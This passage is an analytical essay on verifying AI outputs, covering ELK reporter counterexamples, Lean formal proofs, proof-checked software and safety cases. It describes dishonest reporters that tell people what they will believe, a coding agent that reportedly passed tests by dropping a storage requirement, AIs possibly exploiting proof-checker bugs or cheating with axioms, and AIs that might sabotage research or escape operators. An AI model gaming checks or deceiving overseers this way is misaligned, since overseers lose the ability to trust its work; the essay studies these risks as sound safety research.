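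Barstad's step predictors are human simulators by design, and he relies on the score function to decide when their forecasts are a good guide to the truth. A function that only averaged predicted acceptance would be very short, but one that recognised all the conditions in which people go wrong could be much longer.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising the reporter for complexity. The penalty would select the honest reporter, a direct translator, only when it is simpler than a human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, which has a fixed size. A direct translator only needs to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones, but this translation can become more complicated as the predictor does. If a predictor represents a room as atoms, working out how many people are inside might take a very elaborate translation. Suppose a human simulator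 takes 10 million characters to write down, and a direct translator takes 2 million for a modest predictor but 50 million for a very powerful one. The penalty would select the direct translator for the modest predictor and the human simulator for the powerful one.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as especially hard when the AI's way of modelling the world can differ from ours without limit.

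A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. A direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but if the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may still have to examine a huge number of them, while the reasoning a human simulator needs for the training cases may be fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive and left open the possibility that a clever choice of difficult training cases could give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

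They also considered rewarding reporters that need only the early parts of the predictor's calculation, because the predicted video comes at the end. The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has calculated that the tampering will succeed, that result establishes that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore answer from an earlier part of the calculation by reporting what people will believe instead of whether the diamond is safe.

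Christiano and colleagues come closest to Barstad's contradiction test when they discuss consistency. People could compare a reporter's answers across many situations and penalise inconsistent ones. A bad reporter would then have to learn to look consistent under every check that people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspected that there is always some way to do this, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might make honesty much easier to compute.

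The researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe even one plausible situation in which it failed. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that penalties for length usually fail. Barstad's score functions would also be much smaller than the reporters and built from parts that people supply. But the counterexamples show that he can't assume the simplest successful function is honest, and the penalty may be least reliable when the AI's understanding is furthest from ours.

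In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some proposals involved training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. If the first reporter was a direct translator, small updates might keep its successors honest. The organisation replied that a predictor might start predicting the world in a fundamentally different way, and that extending the direct translator to cover this could take more code than adding a human simulator. Barstad's hope of using trusted systems to check more advanced ones could run into the same difficulty, since a method that works for one generation may not suit the next.

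Other entrants proposed training many different reporters and trusting those that agreed. The Alignment Research Center replied that this helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. Human simulators may also agree with one another, and if training favours them, selecting for agreement will tend to favour them even more. Barstad's second-level test improves on a majority vote because a single honest function can reveal a mistake shared by a thousand others. But the restrictions have to permit that function, and people would have to choose them without knowing whether they had excluded it.

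## How could an argument show that an output meets its specification?

Suppose the operators have a score function with little wiggle room for claims about short programs, and they want an AI to write a sorting program. Put together, Barstad's suggestions give a procedure like this:

1. The operators write the specification: for every list of whole numbers, the program returns a list in ascending order that contains the same items, each the same number of times.
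2. A prover writes a program, along with the best argument it can that the program meets the specification.
3. Another prover writes the best argument it can that the program fails.
4. Step predictors forecast what reviewers would say about each step, and the score function scores both arguments.
5. The operators accept the program, reject it or ask again.

The operators would accept the program if only the argument that it meets its specification scored highly, and reject it if only the argument that it fails did. An argument that the program fails would probably name a list that it gets wrong, so the operators could run the program on that list to check. If neither argument scored highly, they could ask for another program, perhaps a simpler one that is easier to argue about. If both scored highly, the score function would be suspect, so a new program wouldn't help.

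Asking for another program after each rejection gives faulty programs more chances to pass. If each faulty program has a 1% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 will pass. The operators should therefore count their rejections.

The five-step argument for the sorting program needs three more steps:

6. Each swap leaves one fewer pair out of order, and a list of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the program makes at most that many swaps. Every pass except the last makes at least one, so the program stops.
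7. From 3, 5 and 6: for every list of whole numbers, the program returns a list in ascending order that contains the same items, each the same number of times.
8. A program for which 7 is true does everything its users want from it.

Strengthening steps 1 to 7, which are about code and mathematics, does not strengthen step 8, which is about what people want.

### When the specification asks for too little

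If the operators forget half of the specification and ask only for output in ascending order, a prover can submit a program that always returns an empty list. Its argument has two steps: the output is always an empty list, and an empty list is in ascending order because it has no item larger than the next. Both steps are true, so they would pass even with a perfect predictor and an honest score function.

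The mistake is in the step that connects the specification to the users' wishes. Reviewers would rightly agree that people who want a sorting program want its output in ascending order, but they should reject the step if it explicitly includes the claim that this is all those people want.

Adding requirements one at a time shows how easily a specification can still fall short:

| Specification | A program that meets it | Its output for 7, 2, 7 |
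|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Always returns an empty list | Nothing |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ascending order, same values as the input | Drops repeated items | 2, 7 |
| Ascending order, same items the same number of times | Sorts the list | 2, 7, 7 |

*What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* describes Barstad's test for "wiggle room", which asks whether two functions could both satisfy a requirement and still give different outputs for the same input. The first three specifications fail this test because a proper sorting program also meets them. The last one passes because there is only one way to put a given collection of whole numbers in ascending order.

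Even that specification leaves things out. A program that tries every possible order until it finds an ascending one would meet it, but twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and trying them at a billion per second could take up to 77 years. The specification also doesn't forbid the program from sending the list to a stranger. And a requirement can permit exactly one output for every input and still be wrong, as "always return an empty list" does.

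*Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by abandoning the requirement to store data, and the database still passed its tests.

### Checking a proof without predicting anyone's judgement

For the first seven steps, the operators could do without step predictors altogether. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A small part of it, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the axioms by fixed rules. In Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most, step 7 would look roughly like this:

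for all lists *l* of whole numbers, Ascending(sort(*l*)) and SameItems(sort(*l*), *l*)

Lean treats a statement as a type, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is much like the check a programming language does when it rejects code that multiplies a number by a word. Who wrote the proof, and how confident they sound, has no effect on whether the kernel accepts it.

It also catches missing steps, which human reviewers tend to overlook. A Lean proof without step 6 would fail, because by default Lean requires a proof that any program that repeats itself eventually stops.

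Until recently, writing a formal proof took too much work for most purposes. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) says the formal version of his proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. The conjecture is about the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that AI had generated in 11 days.

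The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a harder test because nobody had a proof to translate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI, Claude. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Human experts check Mathlib, which is Lean's main library of mathematics.

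The certification rests on four findings:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, is right.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separately written checkers accept the proof.

Someone could cheat in Lean by declaring the conclusion, or something that implies it, as a new axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) therefore lists every axiom the main theorems depend on, and these are only Lean's three standard ones. The communities also ran the final checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

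The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being told to. In response, Breitner built a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof, and had it ready just in time for the Riemann proof.

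People can be sure of this result without yet understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page draft of an attempted explanation of the proof in classical terms. The 22 November version still relied on thirteen hypotheses without proving them outright. A shortened Lean proof of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November and may make the explanation easier to finish.

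### Who checks the statement?

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. People had good reason to trust the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported it the year before, so the specification was settled before any prover could gain from a mistake in it. The statement is also short, given Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, whose zeros the hypothesis is about.

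Other statements are harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the two sides are equal when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0.

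That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it is easier to prove, as in the empty list example. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that the statement isn't too strong, but it may still be too weak.

Xena discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the statement was right was that the AI had proved it. This is reasonable evidence for a classification, since a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false.

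The mismatch can also be much simpler. OpenAI released about 290 theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a 1960 conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code was a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the code passed its checks could easily have assumed it did.

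This is close to Barstad's suggestion that most of an argument be about mathematics and code, with a few steps connecting those results to what people meant. He points out that a computer-checked proof leaves two claims to argue for: that the checking program works, and that the formal objects represent the intended statements. An argument network could include 17 million lines of Lean as a single step, "this proof passes these checkers", and use its other steps to argue for those two claims.

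Step predictors would then have far fewer steps to score. If only a few dozen were left, people could review them directly. Predictions would be more useful when a statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions, each of which reviewers could compare with the one in a textbook. Operators could also reward provers for finding an output that meets the formal specification but that reviewers would reject, such as the empty list, which an AI would find almost immediately.

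### Proofs about real software

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. These properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. People guided one agent in writing the specification, and other agents wrote the proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

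The result was about 6.5 million lines of proof, resting on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines contain the specification and a description of what each instruction does on the type of processor that runs the code. The proofs are about machine code, the instructions the processor executes, so an error in translating the program into those instructions couldn't invalidate them. But if the description of an instruction is wrong, the proofs don't guarantee what the code will do on a real processor.

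Reviewing 26,000 lines is a lot of work but not impossible. At half an hour for every ten lines, it would take 1,300 hours, or about eight months for one person.

The method also works on a larger scale. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports the figure in its title. However, a proof that attackers can't abuse a library in certain ways doesn't show that the library does what it's meant to do.

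Specifying the whole job can be difficult. Lorica describes lean-zip, a program with a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it always gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged both times would also have that property. The specification can't rule this out by requiring the compressed version to always be shorter, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so no program can shorten every file and still recover them all. Users want a smaller result for the kinds of files they usually have, but a specification that said so would again contain a vague term.

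Some developers are already rearranging their work around this division. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) is a prototype in which a team reviews and signs off on what the software should do. An AI agent then writes the code and a proof that a computer checks, and uses tests where it can't write a proof. The team no longer has to read every line of code, but it spends longer on the plan.

### What other guarantees take for granted

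*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative to predicted judgement that doesn't use a proof assistant. A model, called the prover, gives an answer and then has to convince a verifier, a simple program written by people, that the answer is correct. The verifier must be sound, meaning that for every question and every possible prover, it accepts a wrong answer with at most a small known probability. This holds even if the prover has access to the verifier's code and has far more computing power.

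The researchers trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer would therefore fail the check, whatever pair of integers came with it.

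An ordinary model gave the right answer 99.8% of the time but proved nothing. A model trained on examples of accepted proofs was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. When the training examples also showed intermediate steps of the calculation, the share of answers it proved rose to 96.7%. If a proof fails, the user can ask again or find a better model. Asking again is safe here because this verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

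This is a much stronger guarantee than a step predictor can give, because a predictor that is accurate on average may still fail on exactly the arguments a prover finds. But it requires an exact definition of a correct answer and a verifier that has been proved sound. Amit and colleagues note that such verifiers exist for problems far more complex than common divisors. No such verifier exists for judging whether advice is good.

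*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for obtaining guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that holds within the world model.

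Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that people have no models of things like human biology that are accurate enough to support strong guarantees. The framework allows for uncertainty in the world model, which helps with quantities that people know they can't measure precisely, but helps less with dangers that nobody thought to include. The objection is also weaker for narrow systems. For example, the description of a processor used in the Signal proofs is a fairly good world model.

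A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Developers would train the AI through debate to be honest. The argument needs four claims: the AI has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The paper also lists the open problems that would have to be solved to make the argument convincing.

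| Approach | What it would show | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Self-proving model | This answer is correct, except with a small known probability | "Correct" has an exact definition and the verifier is sound |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The system's effects stay within the specification, or probably do | The world model includes everything that matters, and the specification is right |
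| Debate-based safety case | The system is honest enough for a particular use | Debate training works, honesty lasts, and no single error is disastrous |

The safety case is most like Barstad's argument networks, because people have to judge whether each claim is true and whether the claims together are enough. It is also the only one of the three that tries to deal directly with an AI that might deceive its developers about open-ended work.

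### Asking for an aligned AI system

Barstad's most ambitious request is for the code of a new AI system that answers as honestly as it can and doesn't try to escape or manipulate its operators. An argument that some code meets this request would need steps of very different kinds:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The system can send messages only through one channel | Formal proof, given a correct description of the hardware |
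| The training program adjusts the system as its description states | Formal proof |
| Answers that reviewers call honest really are honest | Judgement about a vague concept |
| The system will be as honest in new situations as in tests | Forecast |
| The operators will keep the system contained | Forecast about people |

The first two steps are similar to what AI systems have already proved about software. But if the new system is a neural network, even a perfect proof about the training program would show only that training followed the instructions, not what the system learned.

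Barstad suggests supporting claims about a system's abilities with safe tests. The provers would design a task that the system would very likely fail if an ability were less reliable than they claim. For example, to test whether a system understands instructions, the operators could have it restate an instruction over and over, as in the game of telephone. The repetition makes a small difference in reliability easy to see. If each restatement keeps the meaning 99% of the time, only about 13% of instructions survive 200 rounds, compared with about 98% at a rate of 99.99%.

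This is a clever way to measure ability, and it would work for many claims that look too vague to test. But a system can understand an instruction perfectly and still disobey it. It might also detect the test. Barstad would combine such tests with methods that make it hard for a program to treat some inputs differently. One such method is rewarding short code, which is difficult to apply to a large neural network.

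He would also let a step refer to a search. For example, a step might be that if an AI can't find any request that the new system answers deceptively, the system is probably honest. People often reason this way when they look for counterexamples, and an AI could search far more thoroughly. But the step is only as reliable as the search, which can't cover situations that nobody knows how to create.

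A high score would therefore be much weaker evidence that an AI system is honest than that a sorting program is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that correct sorting programs get a high score 90% of the time and faulty ones 0.1%. Operators who initially thought a program was as likely to be correct as faulty should be about 99.9% sure it is correct after seeing a high score. If honest AI systems got a high score 60% of the time and dishonest ones 30%, operators who started with the same even odds should be only about 67% sure that a high-scoring system is honest.

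The operators could measure the first two rates by planting faults in sorting programs. To measure the others, they would need many highly capable AI systems already known to be honest or dishonest. They could make dishonest systems on purpose, but those might not resemble a system that became dishonest on its own. Wen and colleagues encountered this difference when their method for detecting flawed code failed on the programs that misled people.

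Adding more formal proof would not make up for uncertainty in the vague or predictive steps. If an argument has six such steps, each with an independent 0.95 chance of being right, the chance that the whole argument is right is at most about 0.74, even if the other ten million steps are certain.

Barstad expects the operators to rely on more than one such argument. The council whose answers they compare could include several AI systems built by different alignment methods, each with its own argument. Agreement among these systems would be less informative than it looks if the same AI designed them all, because that AI could give each one the same flaw.

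Starting with requests that have exact specifications would be safer. An AI could write a verified program that controls what enters and leaves an isolated computer, or a better proof checker. The operators could check these with a proof assistant and then use them to contain and test less trustworthy systems. That would reduce the harm a dishonest AI could do, but it would not make the vague steps about honesty easier to judge.

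Barstad hopes later versions could predict the responses of idealised people instead of real reviewers, first people who are more intelligent and rational, and eventually people who are also morally better. This might avoid the limits of present-day judgement, but developers could no longer test a forecast by asking the person whose response it predicts.
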